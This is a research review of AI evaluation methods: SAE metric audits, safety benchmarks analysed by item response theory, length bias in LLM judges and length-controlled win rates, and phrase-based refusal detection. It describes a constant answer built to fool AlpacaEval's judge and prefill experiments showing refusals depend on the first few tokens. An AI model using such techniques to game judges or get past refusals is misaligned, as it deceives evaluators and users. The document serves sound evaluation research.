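A harder test used four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step sampled. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and calculated the share of each metric's variance that came from the variant rather than the seed or checkpoint. Only seven of 34 metrics passed the cut-off of 20%. Four were basic measurements (three of reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire). The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. For ordinary sparse probing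 with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds gave a different best variant. If the winners were random, this would be expected on about 13 metrics, so Chanin treats the result as an illustration of noise and not as separate evidence.

The metrics agreed only when the SAEs were very different from each other. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the first group of SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Researchers who propose a small change to an existing design are usually comparing similar SAEs, as with the Matryoshka variants.

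### Checking the scores against known features

To check whether the scores reflect the quality of the latents, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. Chanin also built synthetic versions of three evaluations. One probing task, for example, was to detect whether feature 1,347 was active. Chanin then checked whether SAEs with higher scores also had a higher MCC, the average similarity between latents and true features. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test them this way.

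Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE could be expected to learn. It correlated less strongly with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times. Probing also saturated with 16 latents, where accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

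SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with MCC when Chanin zeroed 10 latents, but the correlation was −0.64 with 500 latents zeroed. Even with 10 zeroed, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP with 10 latents had essentially no correlation with MCC.

Chanin also tried shuffling the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. This table puts the results of the different tests side by side:

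| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Trend during training | Share of variance from the variant | Correlation with MCC | Score before and after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.008 | rises | 0.25 | not tested separately | 0.881, 0.881 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | rises | 0.09 | 0.65 to 0.76 (4 latents) | 0.858, 0.857 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | rises | 0.25 | not testable | 0.697, 0.290 |
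| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | rises | 0.16 | not testable | 0.790, 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | falls for two of four SAEs | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.208, −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | rises | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.046, 0.004 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics. But sae-probes, like the other probing and interpretation scores, doesn't use the decoder, so an SAE with a perfect sae-probes score could be useless for steering a model. Shuffling the decoder does change the SCR and TPP scores, so a metric can pass this check and still be a poor measure of quality.

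The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they led. Their lead on RAVEL and absorption is better evidence, though Chanin did not audit absorption.

### Why 113 datasets helped

Averaging over more tasks reduces the noise from the choice of tasks. The five datasets in ordinary sparse probing yield 35 yes-or-no tasks, compared with 113 in sae-probes. If the noise in each task were independent and equally large, this increase would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.8. With five latents, it shrank by a factor of about 1.5. But with one latent, it fell from 0.009 to 0.001, so the number of tasks can't fully explain the drop.

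Sae-probes also changes how the classifier is trained. It tries several strengths of a penalty on the classifier's weights and chooses among them by cross-validation, testing each on data left out of training. This makes a badly chosen penalty less likely to distort the score. Chanin credits both changes and suggests that the other benchmarks also use more datasets and more reliable classifiers.

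Even sae-probes did not separate the Matryoshka variants well when it used 16 latents instead of one or five. The share of variance due to the variant fell to 0.17, below the cut-off.

### Why the steadiest metric is not the most valid

Reconstruction error was the steadiest quality score. Its spread across the four very different SAEs was 14 times its noise between checkpoints, compared with five to seven times for sae-probes. The four Matryoshka variants also ranked in the same order on reconstruction error for all three seeds.

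To calculate an SAE's reconstruction error, researchers compare thousands of numbers for every token. They don't have to train a classifier, select latents or use a language model as a judge. Every SAE is also trained to make this error small.

But that training largely explains the ranking of the Matryoshka variants. The error was lowest for the variant that sampled one nested size per step and highest for the one that sampled four. Each extra size adds a training goal besides accurate reconstruction with the full dictionary, so this order would be expected whatever the quality of the latents. Sae-probes with five latents was also consistent across seeds, but it ranked the variant with two sizes highest, so consistency doesn't show which metric identifies the best variant. TPP with 500 latents also gave the same winner for every seed, even though the score fell during training.

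### Autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

A benchmark may rank SAEs correctly even when all of them are worse than a simpler alternative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets to test for this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the model's activations.

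With many SAEs to choose from, one will probably beat the standard methods on the test data by luck. To avoid this problem, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, then compared test results with and without SAEs among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

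Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no average improvement with small training sets, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. SAEs might have been expected to help more when data were scarce, because their latents are supposed to match concepts already. SAEs also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly but did not fire at all on the French translation.

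An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by using latents from every token in the text instead of only the last one. On 60 of the datasets, this raised the SAEs' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the standard classifiers could also use every token effectively, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

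In a comparison of eight SAE designs published over about 14 months, newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Either the designs had improved little for this purpose or the metric was too noisy to show an improvement, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Saturated safety tests

Safety benchmarks have similar problems, but researchers have to study them differently because they can't retrain dozens of commercial models from new seeds. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that combines five benchmarks into one score. They wanted to know whether it measures a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

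Four of the datasets could plausibly measure this. On three of them, the 81 models had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Developers commonly train models to refuse the kinds of requests in these datasets, which would explain the high scores. The three datasets might still separate weaker models, but they are of little use for comparing the models in this group. Only the scores on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, varied enough to analyse, with an average pass rate of 67%.

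Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test item from the pattern of passes and failures. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If HarmBench measures one attribute, one ability per model should be enough to predict the results. Otherwise, predictions should improve when each model has several abilities.

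Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the results and predicted them from the rest, repeating this with five different splits. They measured log-loss, which is lower when a prediction gives a higher probability to what happened. The best version with one ability scored 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. The typical prediction gave the correct outcome a 72% chance with one ability and a 77% chance with three. The version with three abilities scored better in all five splits.

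The two-parameter formula with one ability did much worse, at 0.470, probably because of a problem with the fit. A simpler version, with the same $a$ for every item, scored 0.330 and fitted the training data better.

The copyright items account for much of the difference, because reproducing a song lyric depends largely on whether the model has memorised it, not only on whether it refuses. Without those items, separate abilities for direct and embedded requests still improved the predictions in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The two estimated abilities were also correlated at 0.785. There is therefore strong evidence that HarmBench mixes refusal with something else, but weaker evidence that refusal itself divides into two attributes.

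A second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured only refusal, models of equal ability should pass a given item equally often, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues found a difference between the developers on 13 items when they matched models on one overall ability, but on only one item when they matched them separately on each of the three abilities. This is consistent with the overall score mixing several attributes, but it doesn't prove it, because the separate abilities are estimated from the same items and may absorb real differences between the developers.

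Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion about whole benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks. A single common factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal, so averaging the two scores would hide the trade-off. They also removed items on which every model had the same result, because such items cannot distinguish between models.

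### What a replacement has to pass

The two audits detect different faults. Chanin could measure noise by repeating tests and retraining SAEs, and could check scores against known features. Stewart and colleagues had only one set of results for each commercial model, so they couldn't separate a training method's effect from random variation between training runs. They also had no correct answer for how safe each model was. They could still detect saturation and show that one score combined several attributes, which Chanin's tests were not designed to do.

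SAE benchmarks may also need that second kind of audit. Interpretation scores usually give every latent equal weight, so a good average can hide poor scores for the latents responsible for most of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that these latents are systematically harder to interpret. In some SAEs, the 10 latents that fire most often account for more than 30% of the activation on a typical input.

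Before a metric replaces one that the training method fixes, it should at least separate methods by more than the variation between training runs. It should also fall when researchers damage the property it is meant to measure, for example by using a random baseline or shuffling the decoder. Where synthetic data exist, the metric should rank the methods in roughly the right order. If the score combines several attributes, researchers should report them separately or justify the weights.

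RAVEL comes closest among the SAE metrics in the table. It has little noise, separates the Matryoshka variants and detects a shuffled decoder. However, nobody can yet check it against known features, and its SAEBench version works only with Gemma-2-2B. Sae-probes has better support from synthetic data, at least indirectly. It suits claims about detecting concepts but not about steering.

A metric may also separate the models in one group but not those in another. HarmBench separated the 81 models partly because the group included many weaker ones. Open models passed 51% of its items on average, while OpenAI's passed 87% and Anthropic's 89%. The last two rates are not far below those on the three saturated datasets.

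## Response length and win rates corrected for it

A length penalty largely determines which of two models will write shorter answers, so researchers usually compare such models by win rate. The judge is often another language model, and many of these prefer long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, although two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Win rate can still vary after a length penalty, but some of that variation may therefore reflect only length.

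### A reward for length alone

In 2023, preference training reliably made answers longer, and nobody knew how much of its benefit came from length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this by replacing the learned reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer $y$ has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for general questions, 250 for technical questions and 120 for dialogue, and otherwise trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in the usual way. This table shows how often a simulated panel of annotators preferred the trained model to the model it started from:

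| Task | Learned reward | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length, regardless of whether the answer was right, reproduced most or all of the measured gain. A preference for longer text among annotators can't fully explain this. On general questions, the length-only reward raised the average answer from 100 tokens to 118. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average rose to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%.

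They suggest that the training objective's penalty for drifting far from the starting model pushed the model towards more descriptive answers and away from repetition. Without that penalty, the length-only reward produced answers of 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%.

They also sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the learned reward rose within each band, where length could hardly change. The rise within bands accounted for 2% of the total rise on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

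### Penalising length in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as that answer's reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the first has to stay to the second. Training raises the reward of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a term for length:

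$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the preferred answer is longer, the new term makes the loss smaller, so the model learns less from that pair. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The length term lowers this weight to 0.27 if the preferred answer is longer and raises it to 0.73 if the preferred answer is shorter.

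Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for dialogue), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers stayed much closer to their original length.

They then compared models whose answers had the same average length, using GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against the preferred answers in the data. The length-regularised models had win rates about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

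The length term seems to have helped by allowing more preference training without longer answers, rather than by improving the answers directly. The models matched on length also differed in $\beta$, because ordinary DPO produced answers that short only with a high $\beta$, which keeps the model close to where it started. When Park and colleagues added the length term without changing $\beta$, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant.

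Two models with the same average response length can still write very different amounts on a particular prompt. *reWordBench* (2025) includes a stricter check, which keeps only pairs of answers whose lengths are within three tokens of each other. Answers obtained with a reward model trained for robustness beat those obtained with an ordinary one in 58%, 57% and 52% of these pairs in the three settings. But only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each setting, so the win rates have standard errors of three to five percentage points, and the 52% result is not evidence of a difference.

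### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Most models on a leaderboard write answers of different lengths, so strict matching by length would discard most of their answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression instead. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

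Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the rival's. They assumed that three things add up to the log-odds of a win:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

$q$ is the probability that model $m$ beats the rival $b$ on instruction $x$. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. The second term adjusts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between them over all instructions, and $\phi$ is how much the judge's verdict depends on the gap. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. The third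 term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

The regression estimates these coefficients from the judge's verdicts. If the two answers are equally long, $\ell_m-\ell_b=0$, and since $\tanh(0)=0$, the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what is left:

$$\text{LC}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

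This table applies the formula to two instructions, with invented numbers. It assumes that $\phi=1.2$ and $s=600$ characters:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Instruction term | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Length gap in characters | +600 | −300 |
| Length term | 1.2 × tanh(1) = 0.91 | 1.2 × tanh(−0.5) = −0.55 |
| Predicted chance of a win | 63% | 22% |
| The same without the length term | 40% | 33% |

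On the first instruction, the correction removes an advantage the model gained by writing more, and on the second it removes a disadvantage. The average win rate falls from 42% to 37%.

The corrected figure keeps two properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 37% into 63%. Dividing a win rate by length would not preserve them.

### How much the correction changed

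Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible, then normally, then in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before controlling for length, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after.

The correction helped less with other models. For an older GPT-4, the range was barely narrower after the correction (21.6% to 33.8%) than before it (9.4% to 23.2%). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it widened slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, although it narrowed relative to the model's average score. Across the models, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from 25% of the average to 10%. A perfect correction might not bring it to zero, because a request for brevity can make an answer worse as well as shorter.

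The correction also improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to prefer long answers, so agreeing with them closely doesn't prove that a score is independent of length.

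Correcting for length changed individual models' win rates a lot. The same older GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the rival's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. An open model tuned with a reward model averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Changing the requested length can still change the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama model trained to follow length requests. Its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

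### When training fixes the length

AlpacaEval estimates $\phi$ separately for each model by checking whether the model does better on instructions where its response is longer relative to the rival's. If training has made the difference in length nearly the same across instructions, there is little variation from which to estimate $\phi$.

Suppose a model always writes about 500 characters more than its rival. The standard deviation $s$ is then tiny, so the scaled gap is large and the tanh is close to 1 on every instruction. Ignoring the instruction term, the log-odds of a win are $\theta+\phi$, where $\theta$ is the model term. A raw win rate of 62% means this sum is 0.5. The model might be better than its rival and gain nothing from length ($\theta=0.5$, $\phi=0$), in which case the length-controlled win rate is also 62%. Or it might be worse and gain a lot from length ($\theta=-0.5$,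 $\phi=1$), in which case the length-controlled win rate is 38%. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, and adding more instructions would not help show which is right.

The regression still produces a number because it penalizes large coefficients. Dubois and colleagues penalized $\phi$ so that the model term would explain as much as possible first. If the length gap never varies, this penalty will tend to leave an advantage from length in the score.

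The penalty is justified because someone could otherwise exploit the correction. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, poor quality and short length coincide, and the regression attributes the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

If every answer is as long as the rival's answer to the same instruction, the length term is zero. The regression still can't estimate $\phi$, but the raw win rate needs no correction.

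The problem arises when training fixes the model's length at a value different from the rival's. Suppose a model trained with a strong length penalty always writes about 800 characters, while its rival averages 2,049. The gap in length then varies only because the rival's length does. The rival probably writes more when a question calls for more, so $\phi$ will also reflect how well the model handles such questions. The instruction term only partly removes this effect. The corrected win rate then describes answers of around 2,000 characters, which the model never writes.

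A judge can still compare two such models directly. If both write about 800 characters on every instruction, there is little difference in length for the judge to reward.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem as a violation of positivity. In causal inference, positivity is the assumption that every kind of subject has some chance of receiving each treatment. Here it requires every model to write some long and some short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check.

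They suspected a violation in one of their own results. They had trained a Llama model to imitate answers from a stronger model, which made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, but on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, its average gain was only 0.5 points on one version and 2.7 on another.

This result is suspicious but not conclusive, because a high length-controlled win rate can have causes other than length, and extreme length doesn't always produce one. In the same study, a differently trained model gained even more on this measure (7.6 points) with only 386 extra characters. Another model wrote 12,669 extra characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 22 points.

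### When longer answers are better

The length term also removes something useful if an answer is long because it contains more of what the reader needs. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond mainly to information, and that length matters because longer answers usually contain more of it. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

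$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy.

Hu and colleagues changed one property of the answers at a time. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, which added length but no information, the judge preferred the original. Toxic or illogical answers with about as much information as the original also lost. When they asked only for more detail, both the information mass and the win rate went up. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 70%.

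These results are good evidence that the judge doesn't simply count words. But entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the reader wants it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. In the original data, the correct answer was the less informative one in only 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance, because the judges had been relying on informativeness even when the more informative answer was wrong.

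Human judges also have difficulty separating quality from length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers of deliberately different quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. It then reversed the lengths and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. The win rate of the better answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths reverses only the effect of length, the average of the two figures, 57%, is the win rate at equal length. About two-thirds of the better answers' original advantage would then come from length. But shortening an excellent answer may remove some of what made it excellent. *JudgmentBench* therefore treats the two-thirds as an association with length and not as a measure of bias.

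The length-controlled win rate can also remove real differences in quality. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the verdict. Removing the effect of length makes sense if the extra text is padding. But if a model wins because it explains a step that its rival skips, the correction removes part of that advantage.

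Hu and colleagues proposed AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of correcting the win rate afterwards. This avoids the regression and its assumptions. However, a terse model and a wordy one are compared with different reference answers, so their win rates are comparable only if the short and long references are equally good for their length. When Hu and colleagues tested a family of open models before and after DPO, DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than on the original AlpacaEval.

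### A constant answer with a high score

Correcting for length does not make the judge reliable in other respects. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AlpacaEval in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with null baselines that give the same answer to every instruction. Simple answers that praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, but one specially constructed answer reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard.

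The error comes mainly from the judge, because the raw win rate was already 76.9%. The length correction raised it by almost ten points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the answer's short length. This is also an extreme case of fixing length at a value other than the rival's. Because the answer was constant, the difference in length varied only with the rival's answers.

No ordinary training method would produce this answer, so the result is weak evidence of how honestly trained models rank. It does show that a high length-controlled win rate is not enough to establish that a model's answers are useful.

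### Correcting the reward model

Researchers can also try to remove length bias earlier, from the reward model. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train or edit the reward model so that its scores depend less on length. A weaker correlation between length and reward is then close to a forced metric, so researchers need other measures to tell whether the reward model improved.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve was steep for short answers and flatter for long ones, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would correct some answers too much and others too little.

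Zhao and colleagues also explain why overall accuracy can hide length bias. In their test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would be 58% accurate without using the answers' content. They therefore reported accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Their method lowered accuracy on the first group and raised it on the second.

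In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a small network to predict which of two answers was longer from the reward model's internal activations. They penalised the reward model when its activations made this prediction easy. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

The models trained with these rewards differed more clearly. DPO with the researchers' penalty produced a model that averaged 405 tokens per response and won 45.3% of comparisons with a fixed rival. The model trained with length-regularised DPO averaged 407 tokens and won 41.0%. Win rate therefore still separated the two methods at nearly equal length, but only weakly, because the benchmark has just 500 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of about two points. The first model also had higher average accuracy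 across nine benchmarks with known answers, at 56.3% compared with 53.3%. With a different starting model, this gap was only about one point.

### Varying length while the answer stays correct

The strongest alternative to a statistical correction is to vary the length of an answer known to be correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026). For each problem, they prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, a wordier version of about 477 words, and a wrong answer of about 184 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given.

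All five reward models tested failed, but in different directions. An older model picked the correct answer far more often when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were over-corrected. They picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. A simple correlation between length and reward would not have revealed the over-correction. One over-corrected model still gave longer answers higher scores on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.267.

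Fein and colleagues repaired the models by finding the direction in their activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, then removing it. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. On the general benchmark, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older model and rose slightly, to 0.305, in the over-corrected one. Aiming for zero correlation would have made the over-corrected model worse.

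The smaller gap on mathematics problems is weak evidence for the repair, because the researchers built the direction from the same kind of answers. The repair's effect on other tasks is more informative. It did little harm there and may have helped slightly. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the repaired models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

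Researchers have built similar tests for judges. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning, and the reverse. Its hardest pairs contain a correct answer with no explanation and a long, persuasive explanation that is wrong. *Penalizing Length* (2025) audits machine translation scores with two tests, one that adds correct content and one that adds words without changing the content. The length-controlled win rate treats both changes alike.

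These tests work best where somebody can check the answer. For advice or an essay, there may be no way to double the length without changing the quality.

For such tasks, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instead asking every model for shorter and longer answers. Researchers could then compare models at several lengths that each one produces, and the regression would have the variation in length it needs. This would cost several times as much as a single test. The results would also depend on how well each model follows the request, and a model trained with a strong length penalty may still write short answers when asked for long ones.

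*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in the prompt, such as "at most 150 words". Nobody then has to guess how long a good answer should be, and a program can check whether the model complied. But training with a length penalty could guarantee a high score on this metric too, since a model that always writes 100 words will satisfy every limit of 100 words or more. A useful test would also need minimum lengths, or limits that vary widely between prompts.

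IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as using a certain format or mentioning a keyword a certain number of times. Li, Cheng and colleagues used it to compare a plain length penalty with their own reward model. Starting from a Llama model that scored 72.8%, training with the plain penalty lowered the score to 65.5%, while training with their reward model raised it to 78.0%. With a weaker starting model, the plain penalty raised the score by 1.3 points and their reward model raised it by 7.4. Because a program does the scoring, a judge's preference for long answers can't explain these differences. However, IFEval doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful or well written, so it can supplement a win rate but not replace it.

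### Length and style on current leaderboards

Chatbot Arena introduced a correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression that ranks the models: the length of the answers and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33).

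Length had the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

Chatbot Arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A model with a fixed response length is therefore less of a problem for Chatbot Arena, which can estimate the effect from votes on other models. This assumes that voters reward extra length equally whichever model wrote it, although one model may fill the space with explanation and another with repetition. The method still needs some models whose length varies, because if each model's responses were always the same length, the length feature would be almost entirely predictable from which two models were being compared.

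Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality that comes with it. They give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Other leaderboards have adopted the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

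Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, has continued to add corrections. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Like the correction for length, these terms can only correct for biases that someone has already noticed.

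In June 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard for models that work as agents. It relies partly on what happens during a session, such as whether users download files or express disapproval. These measures avoid a direct vote between two pieces of text, but they have also needed corrections. One of them, steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model got more chances to pass by making more mistakes and no credit for being right the first time. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge.

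## Refusal rates, harmful content and harmless prompts

A win rate depends on a judge that reads both answers. Many safety tests estimate the refusal rate more simply, by searching each answer for phrases from a list. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I'm unable", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". The *SCANS* (2024) list also has "Sorry", "I don't" and "It is illegal".

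Besides missing refusals in other words, a list can count helpful answers that happen to contain a listed phrase, such as "I don't think you need a permit for that". Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $t$ the share of refusals that the list catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly counts. The measured rate is then

$$\hat r=t\,r+f(1-r)$$

Training a model to open its refusals with a stock phrase pushes $t$ towards 1. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and $f$ is zero. One opens every refusal with a listed phrase, so it scores 90%. The other words its refusals freely and the list matches 60% of them, so it scores 54%, which is 36 points lower entirely because of wording.

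Changes to a model after training can also affect $t$. *SCANS* adjusts a model's internal activations so that the model refuses fewer harmless prompts. The adjusted models sometimes refused in more fixed phrases, which the list covered well, so comparing refusal rates before and after the adjustment would partly measure the change in wording. Three people checked answers from two models and mostly agreed with the list, so the effect was probably small here.

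### Safety training and the first few words

Chat models from 2023 and 2024 very commonly began refusals with stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two of these models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Counting the answers that began with any of these three phrases would have given both models a refusal rate above 95%.

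They then tested the base versions of these models, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. They supplied the first few words of each answer, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful:

| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
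| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

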